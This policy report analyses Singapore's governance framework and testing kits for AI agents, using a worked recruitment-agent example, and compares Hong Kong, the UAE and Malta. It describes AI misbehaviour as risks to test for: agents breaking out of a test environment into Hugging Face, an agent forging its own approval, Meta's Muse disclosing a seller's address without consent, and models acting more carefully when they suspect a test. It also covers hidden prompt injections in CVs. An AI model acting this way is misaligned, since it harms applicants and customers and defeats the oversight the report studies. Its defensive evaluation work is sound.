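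Outside suppliers make responsibility harder to assign. The recruitment agent might use one company's language model, run on another's platform and form part of a third company's hiring software. Version 1.5 of the framework separates platforms from finished applications, which version 1.0 grouped together, and the law firm Baker McKenzie lists this among the key updates. When something goes wrong, each supplier can blame another, so IMDA advises deployers to settle in their contracts who is responsible for security, performance and data protection. It also advises them to ask for features such as logs of the tools the agent used. A small employer may be unable to change a large supplier's standard terms, in which case IMDA suggests finding an alternative or giving the agent a narrower job, such as one without access to sensitive data.

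The framework also asks companies to choose checkpoints where an agent must stop and wait for a person's approval. IMDA suggests them for high-stakes decisions, unusual behaviour and irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, making payments and sending communications. Taken literally, this would require approval for every email an agent sends, so companies still have to decide which messages need it. IMDA also suggests letting users add their own checkpoints, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount.

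Under the framework, approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. The reviewer can accept or reject a straightforward action, but for a more complicated one it may be better to let the reviewer edit the agent's plan. Version 1.5 suggests that reviewers of high-risk actions write down their reasons before they decide. If no reviewer is available, the system should refuse the action.

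Human review does not help much if reviewers approve everything. Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, gets worse as the system improves, because the reviewer sees fewer mistakes and stops looking for them. In version 1.0, IMDA told organisations to audit human oversight regularly but did not explain how. In version 1.5, it suggests tracking how long reviewers take to respond and how often they reject or change what the agent proposes (the override rate). It also recommends looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'.

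These measures are useful but ambiguous. A recruiter who overrides one decision in a hundred may be careless, or the agent may be right the other ninety-nine times. The company could find out which by adding a few cases it knows the agent got wrong and counting how many the recruiter catches.

Reviewers should not rely too heavily on an agent's written reasoning, which IMDA warns may not faithfully explain what the agent did. They need to know enough about the subject to judge the action itself.

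### Technical controls and gradual rollout

The most important technical advice in version 1.5 is to prefer rules that the system enforces over instructions in a prompt, particularly for risky actions. An agent told not to delete records may still do so if the model misinterprets the instruction or an attacker manipulates it, but it cannot delete them through a database tool that has no delete function. System rules also apply to every user, while prompts tend to vary between users.

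IMDA makes an exception for risks that are hard to define in advance. Harmful content, for example, can take many forms, and another AI model may detect it better than a fixed list of banned words. A company that has to rely on a less predictable safeguard like this should add monitoring or human review.

In May 2026, IMDA applied its advice to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can act through apps such as Telegram and Slack and that came with few security controls. This guidance was considerably more specific than the general text. IMDA advised companies not to run OpenClaw unmodified on critical systems or install it on devices that hold sensitive data. It also advised them to divide the work among several agents with narrow roles instead of one that can do everything, and to enforce human approval through the system where possible, since an agent may "forget" a rule in its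 prompt.

Under the framework, companies should test an agent's whole sequence of steps, including its use of tools, before launch. They should then introduce it gradually, starting with trained users, a few trusted tools or low-risk internal systems. After launch, they should record what the agent does and set alerts for events such as repeated attempts to open a forbidden file. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one should stop the agent until somebody has looked at it. Version 1.5 adds that nobody should be able to delete the records of failures.

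It also introduces change management, a procedure for deciding which changes need a new review. A new model, a new tool, worse performance or a change in the law could trigger one. IMDA suggests a light review for minor changes and a full one for a new model or greater autonomy. Changes that affect high-stakes decisions may require the company to reassess the risk immediately. Listing prompt refinement as a minor change can mislead, because adding one sentence about "relevant experience" could change which candidates the recruitment agent shortlists.

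### What users should know

IMDA divides users into two groups. One group, customers and others who deal with a company's agent, mainly needs information. The company should tell them at the point of contact that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do and how it uses their data. They should also know which person to contact if it malfunctions or they disagree with a decision.

Employees who use agents in their own work also need training, including on how agents commonly fail. Both versions warn that people may lose skills when agents take over the routine work from which new staff normally learn. Version 1.5 adds that a company could be unable to operate when its agents stop working. A more immediate problem is that a recruiter who has not read applications for two years may no longer notice when an agent ranks candidates badly.

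Job applicants do not fit well into either group. They do not use the agent, and some never exchange a message with it, but its ranking may decide whether they get an interview. The advice to give people someone to contact if they dispute a decision could cover applicants, but an employer could read it as applying only to people who interact with the agent.

### The recruitment agent in practice

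Many designs for the recruitment agent would fit the framework. The one below is fairly cautious because IMDA names hiring as an area where biased agents could treat people unfairly. Suppose 400 people apply for one job and the company can interview 20.

| Task | What the agent may do | What the system prevents | Human checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read applications | Open files for this vacancy | Opening other personnel records or browsing the web | None |
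| Rank candidates | Save a draft score with reasons | Changing applications or the job criteria | A recruiter approves the shortlist and reads a random sample of low-ranked applications |
| Book interviews | See free times and send a standard invitation | Inviting anyone not on the approved shortlist | None, unless a candidate asks for a different arrangement |
| Send rejections | Prepare a standard letter | Sending it without a recorded approval | A recruiter approves each rejection |

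The agent has its own account, and the head of recruitment is responsible for it. The agent works on behalf of a named recruiter, can see only what that recruiter can see, and loses its access when the vacancy closes.

The company could divide the work between two agents, so that the one reading CVs has no access to email. A hidden instruction in a CV might still improve that candidate's score, but it could not make the agent email other applicants. The recruiter could catch the false score when approving the shortlist. X0PA, a recruitment software company that contributed a case study to version 1.5, also keeps human checkpoints at shortlisting and final selection.

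Approving the shortlist is not enough, because a recruiter who looks only at the top 20 will never find a good candidate whom the agent ranked 200th. The random sample and the separate check on rejections are meant to catch such candidates. Spending two minutes on each of the 380 rejections would take almost 13 hours. At five seconds each, the review would take about half an hour, but the recruiter would probably read very little. The company therefore has a financial incentive to let the recruiter rush the checks, which would make them ineffective.

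The logs should therefore cover the recruiter as well as the agent. For each candidate, they should record the version of the model and its instructions, the files the agent opened, its score and reasons, and every tool it used. They should also record who approved the result, how long they took and what they changed. Since the agent's stated reasons may be unreliable, the company should also compare how often candidates from different groups reach the shortlist. The logs contain personal data, so few people should have access to them. IMDA does not suggest how long to keep them.

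Applicants should see a notice before they submit the form. It would say that an AI agent will read and rank their application, which information the agent will use, and that a recruiter decides whether to reject them. The interview invitation would say that an agent sent it and name a person who can make other arrangements, for example for a candidate with a disability. The rejection letter would explain how to ask for another review by a person. Recruiters need to know what the agent tends to get wrong, such as unusual career paths.

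For the first few vacancies, recruiters could make their own rankings without seeing the agent's and then compare the two. If the results are good, the company could let the agent book interviews and, only later, prepare rejections. The company should avoid changing the model or instructions while a vacancy is open, because the agent would then judge some applicants differently from others. If the supplier forces an update, the agent should rank all the applicants again.

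### What the framework leaves open

A less cautious company could let the same agent reject candidates automatically, have a recruiter check a few of the decisions each month, and still say that it followed the framework. IMDA recommends approval for irreversible actions. The company could argue that a rejection is reversible because it can always write to the candidate again, and nobody has the job of deciding whether that argument is acceptable.

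One reason is that the advice contains no numerical thresholds. A "low" override rate may indicate careless reviewers, but IMDA does not define "low". An alert should go off after "too many" repeated uses of a tool, and the company chooses how many. The closest the advice comes to a threshold is an example of unusual behaviour, a delivery route twice as long as the median. For hiring, IMDA gives no figure for how large a gap between men's and women's chances of being shortlisted should worry the company.

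The framework also does not require companies to report anything, so they need not tell IMDA that they use an agent or that it has wrongly rejected a hundred people. IMDA recommends reporting only within the company or between the company and its users. The framework therefore gives the government no reliable way to learn how often agents fail, although this information would help it improve its advice. Companies can volunteer case studies, but they have little reason to volunteer embarrassing ones.

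The framework has no test of compliance. IMDA offers factors, examples and good practices, but does not state which of them a company must adopt before it can claim to follow the framework. Two suppliers of recruitment agents could both claim to follow it, even if one requires approval for every rejection and the other for none. A customer would have to examine both products to discover the difference.

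Some risk always remains after a company has taken precautions. IMDA calls this residual risk and lets each organisation decide whether it is tolerable. But in recruitment, the company gets the savings while the rejected candidates suffer most of the harm. The company may care about missing good employees or damaging its reputation, but it has less reason to worry about an unfair rejection that nobody discovers. This seems a more serious weakness than the missing numbers, because a company could assess the risk accurately and still accept too much of it on other people's behalf.

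In February 2026, Chmura made the related criticism that version 1.0 relied on organisations to recognise their own high-risk actions and to keep supervising agents properly as the agents spread. Under pressure to cut costs, staff might approve large numbers of actions without checking them, and managers might gradually relax the controls. Chmura cited no companies where this had happened, but the arithmetic of the 380 rejections makes the prediction plausible. Measuring the override rates and response times in version 1.5 would help a company detect the problem, but a manager who is relaxing the controls can also decide not to measure them.

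The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, has written a framework for examiners who assess how banks use advanced AI, including agents (OCC, 2026). It includes a method for assigning systems to risk tiers, but the tiers are only illustrative, so they are not very different from IMDA's risk factors. The main difference is that outside examiners use the OCC framework to evaluate banks, whereas companies in Singapore use the agent framework to evaluate themselves.

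### The case for flexibility

IMDA has good reasons not to set numerical limits. Agents do very different things, so a limit that suits one may be useless for another. A rule requiring approval for payments above S$500 would constantly interrupt an agent that buys parts for an airline, but would be too loose for one that manages a pensioner's bank account. Risk also depends on the combination of tools, data and supervision, which the company knows better than the government does.

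A numerical target can also distort reviewers' behaviour. If IMDA told companies that reviewers should override at least 5% of decisions, some reviewers would reject good decisions to reach the target, and others might stop looking for errors once they had reached it. Nobody yet has enough experience with agents to know whether 5% would be right for recruitment, let alone for other uses.

MDDI presented version 1.0 as part of an approach that sets guardrails while leaving space for innovation. Guidance is easy to revise, and IMDA published version 1.5 only four months after version 1.0. A small employer may benefit from choosing the advice that applies to it, since it would not have the resources to follow all 53 pages.

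These arguments are convincing against fixed numbers, but they don't justify companies keeping their own numbers private. IMDA could recommend that each company record its thresholds and the residual risk it accepts before launch, and disclose both to customers and the people the agent affects. The company would still choose the limits. A job applicant could then learn whether an employer checks every rejection or only one in fifty, and a business customer could compare suppliers. The recommendation would be voluntary, like the rest of the framework, though some companies would no doubt object to publishing this information.

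By October 2026, MDDI held that its existing guidelines covered agents, but it was reviewing the safeguards, Tan (2026) reported in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*. Teo defended a "risk-based and multi-layered approach" as a way to manage risks while allowing innovation. She also said that the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses as systems grow more* (2026). To apply them, officials would have to decide which uses count as high-risk, a decision that the agent framework currently leaves to each company.

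## How do Singapore's testing kits and tester accreditation work?

IMDA's agent framework advises companies to test before launch whether an agent completes tasks accurately, follows policy and uses its tools properly. The test procedures are in separate testing kits. A company can run the tests itself or hire a testing firm, and since October 2026 it has been able to choose a firm that the AI Verify Foundation has accredited.

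| Tool | What it is for | What a company gets |
|---|---|---|
| AI Verify | Conventional AI, such as a model that scores loan applications | A checklist of processes and software for technical tests |
| Project Moonshot | Language models and applications built on them | Software that sends prompts and scores the answers |
| Starter kit, January 2026 | Chatbots and other applications that generate text | Written test methods for five risks |
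| Starter kit, October 2026 | AI agents | Written guidance in four steps |

### AI Verify and Project Moonshot

The checklist in AI Verify follows 11 internationally recognised principles, according to the AI Verify Foundation. One item recommends that organisations "carry out regular tests to evaluate for safety and possible harms". A company might support its answer with a written procedure or a test report. This evidence shows whether the company has a testing process, but the company could still ignore the results.

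The software tests a model's fairness, robustness and explainability. Suppose an employer has an older model that scores applicants from a table of qualifications and years of experience. The fairness test compares the model's errors across groups, such as how often it rejects qualified women and qualified men. The robustness test alters the inputs slightly and measures how much accuracy falls. The explainability test estimates how much each column contributed to the scores.

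These tests suit a model that gives one score or category, which a tester can compare with a known answer, but a chatbot can answer the same question well in many ways. IMDA extended the checklist to generative AI in 2025, but the Foundation had already launched Project Moonshot, separate software for testing language models. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, the user connects an application, enters an access key and picks a test, such as one that checks whether the application discloses private data. Moonshot then sends the prompts and scores the replies. Software can check some replies by matching text, but others need a person or a second language model as judge, and either can be wrong.

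### The 2025 pilot and the sandbox

IMDA based its newer kits partly on the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which it and the Foundation announced in February 2025 at an international AI summit in Paris. In the pilot, 17 companies and 16 specialist testers worked in pairs between March and May. The companies came from ten industries, including finance and healthcare, according to PR Newswire.

The pairs tested whole applications. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* notes that most earlier work had focused on the safety of the underlying models, but connecting a model to a company's data and software creates more points of failure. A hospital's chatbot may use an excellent model and still give bad advice because it retrieved outdated guidelines.

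A main finding was that risks depend heavily on industry, use, language and culture, and that companies found it hard to narrow general risks down to specific tests. The organisers recommended involving subject experts throughout. A later project, in which Dynamo AI tested a customer service chatbot for the company Fourtitude.asia, supports the finding. The tests covered the usual risks, as well as religious, racial and political sensitivities and remarks about royalty. According to the AI Verify Foundation, the two companies concluded that "guardrails", the filters on a chatbot's inputs and outputs, cannot simply be copied from one setting to another.

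Pilot participants asked for more sharing of good practice, standards for what to test and how, accreditation, and more automation, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025). IMDA published a draft starter kit in May 2025 as a first response. Tan, in *Opening Keynote by SMS Tan Kiat How at ATxSummit Day 2*, presented it as a way for businesses to act "on their own terms and at their own pace". The accreditation programme followed a year later. Almost half the organisations in the pilot were testing firms, which stand to gain customers from standards and accreditation, so the requests may reflect what testers wanted more than what their clients needed.

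In July 2025, the pilot became the permanent Global AI Assurance Sandbox. The testing firm works in its own systems or its client's, as the sandbox does not include a software environment. Neither IMDA nor the Foundation runs any tests, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025). Participants do not have to follow the starter kit, but IMDA wants to know which parts they found irrelevant and why. Regulators may observe a project if the participants agree, but they do not certify the application afterwards.

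Participants publish their methods and difficulties, but the test results stay confidential. Confidentiality probably attracts companies that would otherwise stay away, and IMDA learns which tests are practical. But the public cannot learn how many applications failed, or whether their owners fixed them. By the time the Foundation announced accreditation in May 2026, the sandbox had covered 30 applications, including some agents, according to The Edge Singapore. Even a count of how many had a serious fault would have been useful to other companies.

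### The starter kit for language-model applications

IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) describes five risks and how to test for them. The May 2025 draft covered four. Version 1.0, which IMDA published in January 2026 after hearing from more than 60 companies, added bias in decision-making. The examples in the right-hand column are for a chatbot that answers job applicants' questions and summarises their CVs for recruiters.

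| Risk | How to test for it | A failure in recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Ask questions with known answers, and some outside the application's subject | The chatbot invents a parental leave policy |
| Bias in decision-making | Compare results across groups, or change one personal attribute and see what happens | A summary becomes less favourable when only the name changes |
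| Undesirable content | Try to obtain hateful or illegal text, and record how easy it was | The chatbot insults an applicant's religion |
| Data leakage | Try to extract sensitive information | It reveals another applicant's salary |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Send instructions meant to override the safeguards, directly or inside a document | A hidden line in a CV changes the summary |

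IMDA recommends starting with output testing, which checks only what the application produces. If the results are poor, the company can use component testing to find the cause inside the application. For example, a chatbot that invents a leave policy might have failed to find the right document, or might have misread it. The company would have to fix the search in the first case, and perhaps the model or its instructions in the second.

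IMDA also suggests measuring whether an application is too cautious to be useful, since a chatbot could avoid leaking salaries by refusing every question.

The kit has no universal pass mark. IMDA argues that a medical diagnosis application needs to be more accurate than one that handles general enquiries, and lets each organisation choose its own threshold. The organisation is supposed to do this in the first step, before any testing. The order matters because a company that has already seen its score can pick a threshold just below it. But nobody checks when the company chose its threshold. Passes from two suppliers are also hard to compare, because their thresholds can differ.

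Public benchmarks would make comparison easier, and IMDA recommended ten. In January 2026, six of the ten were still in development, including all five that IMDA was building for Singapore and Southeast Asia. Only two were available in Moonshot. A law firm that wanted to check a chatbot's knowledge of Singapore law had to write its own questions, which takes expertise that small companies lack. IMDA recommended no benchmarks for bias or data leakage because what counts as fair or sensitive differs too much between applications.

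### The agent kit's four steps

IMDA released the Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability on 14 October 2026. It draws on sandbox projects and on work by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which tests models. According to Chee, companies can use it to check which tools an agent used, what information it accessed, what it decided along the way, and whether it stayed within its permissions. They can also check whether the safeguards work.

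AsiaOne lists the four steps as identifying risks, designing tests, analysing results and logs, and then monitoring and retesting. The company could use these steps to check whether its recruitment agent ever sends a rejection letter without approval. In the cautious design described earlier, the agent may prepare these letters but needs a recruiter's approval to send them.

**Identify risks.** The company first has to decide exactly what counts as a failure. A good definition covers any message that tells a candidate they are out of the running and goes out before a recruiter approves it. Covering only rejection letters would be too narrow, because the agent can also write to candidates when it books interviews, and it might cancel one with a note that the position is no longer available.

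To design the tests, the tester builds a copy of the recruitment system with invented applicants and email addresses that don't reach anyone. In some runs, the approval is missing. In others, the recruiter has approved a different candidate with a similar name, or the CV contains a hidden claim that the recruiter has already agreed. The tester should also include ordinary cases with a valid approval, since an agent that never sends anything would pass all the other tests.

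The test copy has to be separate from real systems, or an agent that fails a test could send a real rejection. More capable agents need stronger isolation. According to Chee, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a repository of AI software, to complete a task.

**Analyse results and logs.** The tester counts the failures and reads what the agent did in each run. If the agent sent a letter after misreading a candidate's name, the company may need to make it identify candidates by application number. If it obeyed the hidden line in the CV, the company has a security problem.

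After launch, the company compares outgoing messages with recorded approvals. It repeats the tests when it changes the model, the instructions or the tools.

### Why the path matters as well as the outcome

Suppose a test ends with a rejection letter in the right candidate's inbox and an approval in the record. A tester who checked only the outcome would pass the agent, but the log might show that the agent entered the approval itself, using the recruiter's account. In another run, the agent tries to send the letter but fails because the email server is down. Both outcomes look safe, but the agent broke the rule in the first run and tried to break it in the second.

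In a similar real case from Canada, Meta's Muse agent was handling a sale on Facebook Marketplace when it gave the buyer the seller's home address and arranged a visit without telling the seller. The agent did well if judged only by whether it found a buyer and agreed a time. Eight months before the kit came out, Teo said in *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo* that tests of agents must cover "the in-between steps" as well as the output.

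Examining the path also helps find the weak point in a long task. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 99% of the time, it will complete the whole task correctly only about 90% of the time, assuming that errors are independent and the agent never corrects them. Companies at an AI Verify Foundation event on agents were concerned about such errors. They concluded that benchmarks are better for testing single components than the finished agent, and that a company should log every step from the first day.

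Tests can be too strict about the order of an agent's steps. An agent may read the CV before or after the job description, and a test that requires one order would fail runs in which nothing went wrong. It is usually better to specify a few actions that must happen, such as approval before sending, and a few that must not. The log also has to come from the tools and the email server, because an agent that can write its own log can leave things out.

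### How many test runs are enough?

Even if the recruitment agent never sends a rejection without approval in 300 test runs, it might still do so occasionally. The number of runs determines how often it could fail without the tester noticing.

If the agent fails in a fraction *p* of tasks, the chance that it passes 300 independent runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For a failure rate of 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tester who sees 300 clean runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. More generally, after *n* runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

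A recruitment platform that runs the agent for many employers might handle 5,000 tasks a day. At that volume, an agent with 300 clean runs could still make as many as 50 unapproved rejections a day.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this permits in 5,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 500 |
| 300 | About 1% | 50 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 5 |
| 15,000 | About 0.02% | 1 |

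The true rate could be well below the upper bound, or even zero. But to show by testing alone that the agent makes at most one such mistake a day, a company would need 15,000 clean runs. That may be affordable if software can set up and score each run, but it is unrealistic if a recruiter has to read every log.

The calculation assumes, among other things, that the runs are independent. If the tester uses ten CVs thirty times each, the agent may treat each CV similarly every time, and the 300 runs could provide little more evidence than ten. Ten runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 26%.

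The test cases also have to resemble real cases and include each kind in the same proportion. Invented applicants often have tidy CVs, whereas real ones send scanned documents, withdraw and reapply, or write in two languages. Attackers are a harder problem because they do not choose their inputs at random. An applicant who finds a hidden instruction that works can share it, and hundreds of others may use it the next day. The rule of three does not account for this, so the company also needs red teaming.

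The tester must also recognise failures. If the scoring software misses one failure in five, the upper bound on the failure rate after 300 apparently clean runs rises from 1% to 1.25%. And the agent in use must be the one the tester examined, so if the supplier updates the model, the earlier results don't cover the updated agent.

A company can also mislead itself by repeating a test until its agent passes. An agent that fails an average of once in 200 tasks still has a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If the company repeats the 300 runs after each bad result without fixing the agent, it will more likely than not get a set with no failures within three attempts. The report should therefore include every set of runs, including those with failures.

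The company has a better way to test for this failure than thousands of runs. The cautious design's email tool blocks any rejection that lacks a recorded approval, so the tester can concentrate on ways around the block, such as the interview tool or a forged approval. The company still has to estimate bias in the rankings from samples, because there is no single forbidden action for a tool to block.

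### What accreditation covers

A company that lacks the staff for this work can hire a testing firm, but it may struggle to judge which firms are good. The Foundation announced an accreditation programme on 18 May 2026 and named the first five firms on 14 October: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five had expressed early interest in May. Advai and Ernst & Young had too, but they were not in the first group, possibly because they did not apply.

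AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* sets out the criteria for accrediting testing firms. The Foundation checks a firm's technical competence by comparing the services the firm claims to offer with guidelines such as the January starter kit. It also looks at the firm's track record, finances and capacity, and whether its declared business matches what it can do. Firms pay no fee but must reapply each year, and the Foundation can raise its standards in the meantime.

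Firms must also show a commitment to doing business in Singapore. The requirement reflects the government's wish to build a local testing industry and has little to do with whether a firm can test an AI system. It may keep out good foreign firms that would rather work from abroad.

The Foundation warns buyers that even an accredited firm's assessment covers only an agreed set of risks at one point in time. It does not cover risks that emerge later, differences between the test setting and the real one, problems in connections with other companies' systems, or changes after the test. The buyer is still responsible for deciding whether to accept the remaining risk.

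These exclusions are reasonable for a chatbot that answers questions from a fixed set of documents, but for an agent they leave out much of what can go wrong. The recruitment agent works through calendars, email and an applicant database, often from different suppliers, and any of these can change in the week after the test. The accreditation page also refers to generative AI applications and names the January kit, which IMDA wrote before it had a kit for agents. A company that wants an agent tested should therefore check that the testing firm's accredited scope includes tool use and permissions.

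Commercial pressure is another weakness, because the company that wants a favourable report usually chooses and pays the tester. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they can face legal or professional penalties for a bad audit. The Foundation can decline to renew a careless firm's accreditation, which may be a serious threat once large customers insist on accredited testers. The threat would be stronger if the Foundation repeated a sample of each firm's tests and published its findings.

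### When a model suspects a test

All these methods rely on an agent behaving the same way in a test as in actual use, which is not always a safe assumption. Advanced models sometimes write in their reasoning that they may be in a test, and this could lead them to behave more carefully than they otherwise would.

A model that considers whether it is being tested may behave just as well when it thinks nobody is watching. A test with 300 ordinary job applications may also look so much like normal work that the model has little reason to suspect a test. Still, a good result from a model that suspects a test is weaker evidence than the same result from one that does not.

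The rule of three assumes that test runs are representative. If a model is more careful whenever its inputs look like a test, 15,000 clean runs measure only how it behaves when it is being careful, and more runs do not solve this problem. Testers can make the inputs look less like a test by using realistic names, messy documents and past applications with the personal details replaced. The company can also let the agent process real applications for a few weeks while a recruiter makes all the decisions. That trial contains few artificial details for the model to detect.

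Continuous monitoring helps more because it covers the agent's real work. It can reveal a fault that appears only with unusual applications or one that began with a recent update. Monitoring for unapproved rejections can be simple and complete. Software compares every outgoing message with approval records that the agent cannot edit, and raises an alarm if one does not match. This works regardless of what the model infers about its situation.

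Monitoring is slower when a person has to judge each case. Suppose the agent wrongly gives a good candidate a very low score in one task out of a thousand, or five times a day on the large platform. A recruiter who checks 100 random tasks a day would see one of these errors about every ten days, and the agent would have made about 50 of them in that time. The recruiter would also have to recognise the mistake, which is difficult when the agent has written a plausible explanation for the score.

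Reading the model's written reasoning might help the recruiter, but it does not always show how the model reached its answer. Watching only the agent's actions has limits too, because a low score looks the same in the log whether the agent gave it for a good or bad reason. A company should therefore be wary of relying on a single monitor, especially one that reads the agent's own account of what it did.

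Monitoring also detects most failures only after they happen. The company can apologise to a candidate whom the agent wrongly rejected and reopen the application, but the candidate may have taken another job. If the agent has sent personal data to a stranger, the company cannot get it back. The company still needs to block actions like these or require human approval before the agent takes them.

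## What have other small jurisdictions done?

Singapore has published more on AI agents than any other small jurisdiction, but Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates also issued documents about them in 2026. Malta started certifying AI systems in 2020, and Rwanda worked with Singapore on advice for other small states. New Zealand has a light-touch strategy that covers AI in general.

| Jurisdiction | Instrument | Subject | Intended users | Aim abroad |
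|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | Privacy guidance, August 2026 | Agents | Organisations and individuals that handle personal data | None stated |
| United Arab Emirates | Deployment programme and practical guide, 2026 | Agents | Government departments | To be the first government to use agents on this scale |
| Malta | Voluntary certification, 2018, extended to AI in 2020 | AI in general | Technology companies | Secondary, though officials welcomed foreign interest |
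| New Zealand | Strategy and business guidance, 2025 | AI in general | Businesses | To lead on responsible frameworks |
| Rwanda, with Singapore | AI Playbook for Small States, September 2024 | AI in general | Officials in small states | To help other small states and influence global discussion |

### Hong Kong: guidance from a regulator with powers

Hong Kong addressed AI agents through its existing privacy law. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data (PCPD), which enforces that law, published *Protecting Personal Data Privacy in the Use of Agentic AI* on 25 August. PCPD (2026) makes nine recommendations and links most of them to legal principles. For instance, organisations may not use personal data for a new purpose without consent, so PCPD advises them to define what an agent may use data for and when a person must supervise it. An agent that can read a company's whole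 mailbox could easily break the consent rule by using customers' complaints to decide who receives advertisements.

The guidance is voluntary, but it is based on binding duties under privacy law. The law firm Linklaters tells businesses that it shows what PCPD regards as compliant, so companies have a stronger reason to read it than if it were only good advice. The disadvantage is that privacy law covers only some of the harm agents can do. An agent could order the wrong stock or crash a supplier's website without involving anyone's personal data.

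PCPD also provides a checklist that runs from choosing an agent to uninstalling it, and parts of it are more concrete than Singapore's agent framework. For example, users should not give an agent administrator rights over the operating system, and should stop the agent before removing it. Many of the recommendations apply to individuals as well as organisations.

Hong Kong seems to have imported more of this guidance than it has exported. PCPD took its definition of agentic AI from guidelines that a Chinese national standards committee had published only a month earlier, and drew on them for the checklist. PCPD says in a press statement, *Privacy Commissioner's Office (1) Follows up on Three Cases Involving Misuse* (2026), that it also referred to guidance from other jurisdictions, which it does not name. Singapore may be one of them, since both governments ask for human control over high-stakes,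 irreversible and unusual actions and give the permanent deletion of data as an example. They could also have drawn on a common source. Conventus Law, a legal publisher, describes PCPD as joining a group of data protection authorities that had already set out what they expect of agents.

Hong Kong might still pass parts of the Chinese guidelines on to officials who do not read Chinese, because PCPD publishes its guidance in English and lets anyone adapt it.

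The regulator has also collected data on who uses its voluntary frameworks, which is rare. According to PCPD's *The Privacy Commissioner's Office has Completed Compliance Checks on 60 Organisations* (2026), 57 of the organisations used AI, 24 of them with personal data. Of those 24, 15 had consulted PCPD's advice on AI and seven more planned to. The proportion was the same as the year before. PCPD finished these checks three months before it published the agent guidance, so they cover only the use of its earlier advice.

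All the organisations that had consulted PCPD's main AI framework kept a person in control of decisions. But 19 of the 24 organisations did so overall, so at least four of the nine that had consulted none of PCPD's advice must have done the same. Organisations that read guidance may also be more careful to begin with. Half of the 60 organisations had more than 500 employees, and all 60 were answering a regulator that could take action against them, which gave them a reason to present themselves well.

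PCPD has some reach abroad through the Global Privacy Assembly, an international body of data protection authorities. Its members are regulators rather than states, so Hong Kong can take part. In GovInsider's *Proactive AI governance the mantra for HK's Privacy Commissioner*, the commissioner, Ada Chung, said her office had co-sponsored two AI resolutions that the assembly adopted unanimously. One is about meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI. Co-sponsorship does not show how much of the text Hong Kong wrote, and regulators can vote for a resolution without changing anything at home.

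### The United Arab Emirates: influence by example

The United Arab Emirates has focused on using agents. In April 2026, its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced a framework to deploy them across half of government sectors and operations within two years, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. At a cabinet meeting in May, he said that ministers had defined how to govern the programme and that the country would be the first to use agents on this scale, Dubai Media Office reported.

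The programme is not soft law in the way Singapore's agent framework is, because a cabinet can order its own departments to take part. It does include guidance, however. UAE Government's *Agentic AI for Government Services* (2026) refers officials to a practical guide on designing public services with agents. Dubai Media Office's *Digital Dubai launches AI Integration Matrix Framework to accelerate AI adoption* describes a white paper on how departments can move from separate AI projects to a connected system.

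Dubai also started a programme in May to encourage private companies to use agents. The Next Web (2026) called it "industrial policy applied to technology adoption" and pointed out that businesses also need to know which decisions an agent may legally make by itself.

If the programme succeeds, the country could gain influence because its officials will have experience that few others have. A minister from another country who wants agents to process licence applications would probably rather visit a department that already uses them than read a framework. But the practical guide is available only in Arabic, so officials in Egypt or Jordan can read it but most of the governments that negotiate AI standards would need a translation.

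The 50% target is a poor measure of whether the agents work well. A department under pressure to meet it might relabel an existing chatbot as an agent or shorten testing. Other governments would learn more from published error rates and accounts of services where agents failed, but a government that wants to be first has little incentive to release them.

### Malta: an early start with little visible uptake

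Malta's technology regulator, the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, began offering voluntary certification for blockchain systems in 2018 and extended the scheme to AI in 2020. *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Ellul, McCarthy et al., 2021) presented it as the first national framework for AI assurance from an authority with legal powers. Ellul chaired the authority and McCarthy had been its first chief executive, so they were describing their own work.

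Singapore's ministers mostly defend voluntary frameworks by saying that they do not yet know which rules would work. Ellul and colleagues defended Malta's voluntary scheme by arguing instead that governments should regulate activities, whatever technology people use for them. For example, insurance law should stop insurers from discriminating against customers, whether an employee, an ordinary program or an AI system sets the price. A general AI law would also have to define AI, and many programs are borderline cases. Under the Maltese scheme, other authorities could make an audit compulsory where they thought the risk justified it. The financial regulator did this for cryptocurrency businesses, and the health authority did it for the national COVID-19 tracing app.

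According to the academic paper *AI Certification* (2021), applicants to Malta's certification scheme had to describe how they developed and maintained the system, how it handled failures and who was responsible for it. An accredited auditor then had to confirm the result. Each certificate covered one system in one use. *AI Certification* rated the scheme as highly feasible because Malta had a regulator dedicated to it, and reported that the scheme's organisers expected government buyers, businesses and consumers to create demand for certification.

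There seems to be no published total of the certificates Malta issued. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority approved at least five auditors, according to its *MDIA certifies its fifth Systems Auditor*, but a scheme can have many auditors and few customers. The lack of a total does not mean that nobody applied, but without one Malta cannot demonstrate much uptake, and the indirect evidence is not encouraging.

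The Malta Digital Innovation Authority has since replaced the 2018 certification, according to its *Annual Report & Financial Statements* for 2025. Its *Technology Assessment Recognition Framework* describes the new scheme, which has four levels. A company can begin with a self-assessment, then move on to a sandbox and a review, but it receives a certificate only at the top level. The easier levels suggest that full certification was too demanding for many applicants, although the authority does not give this as its reason.

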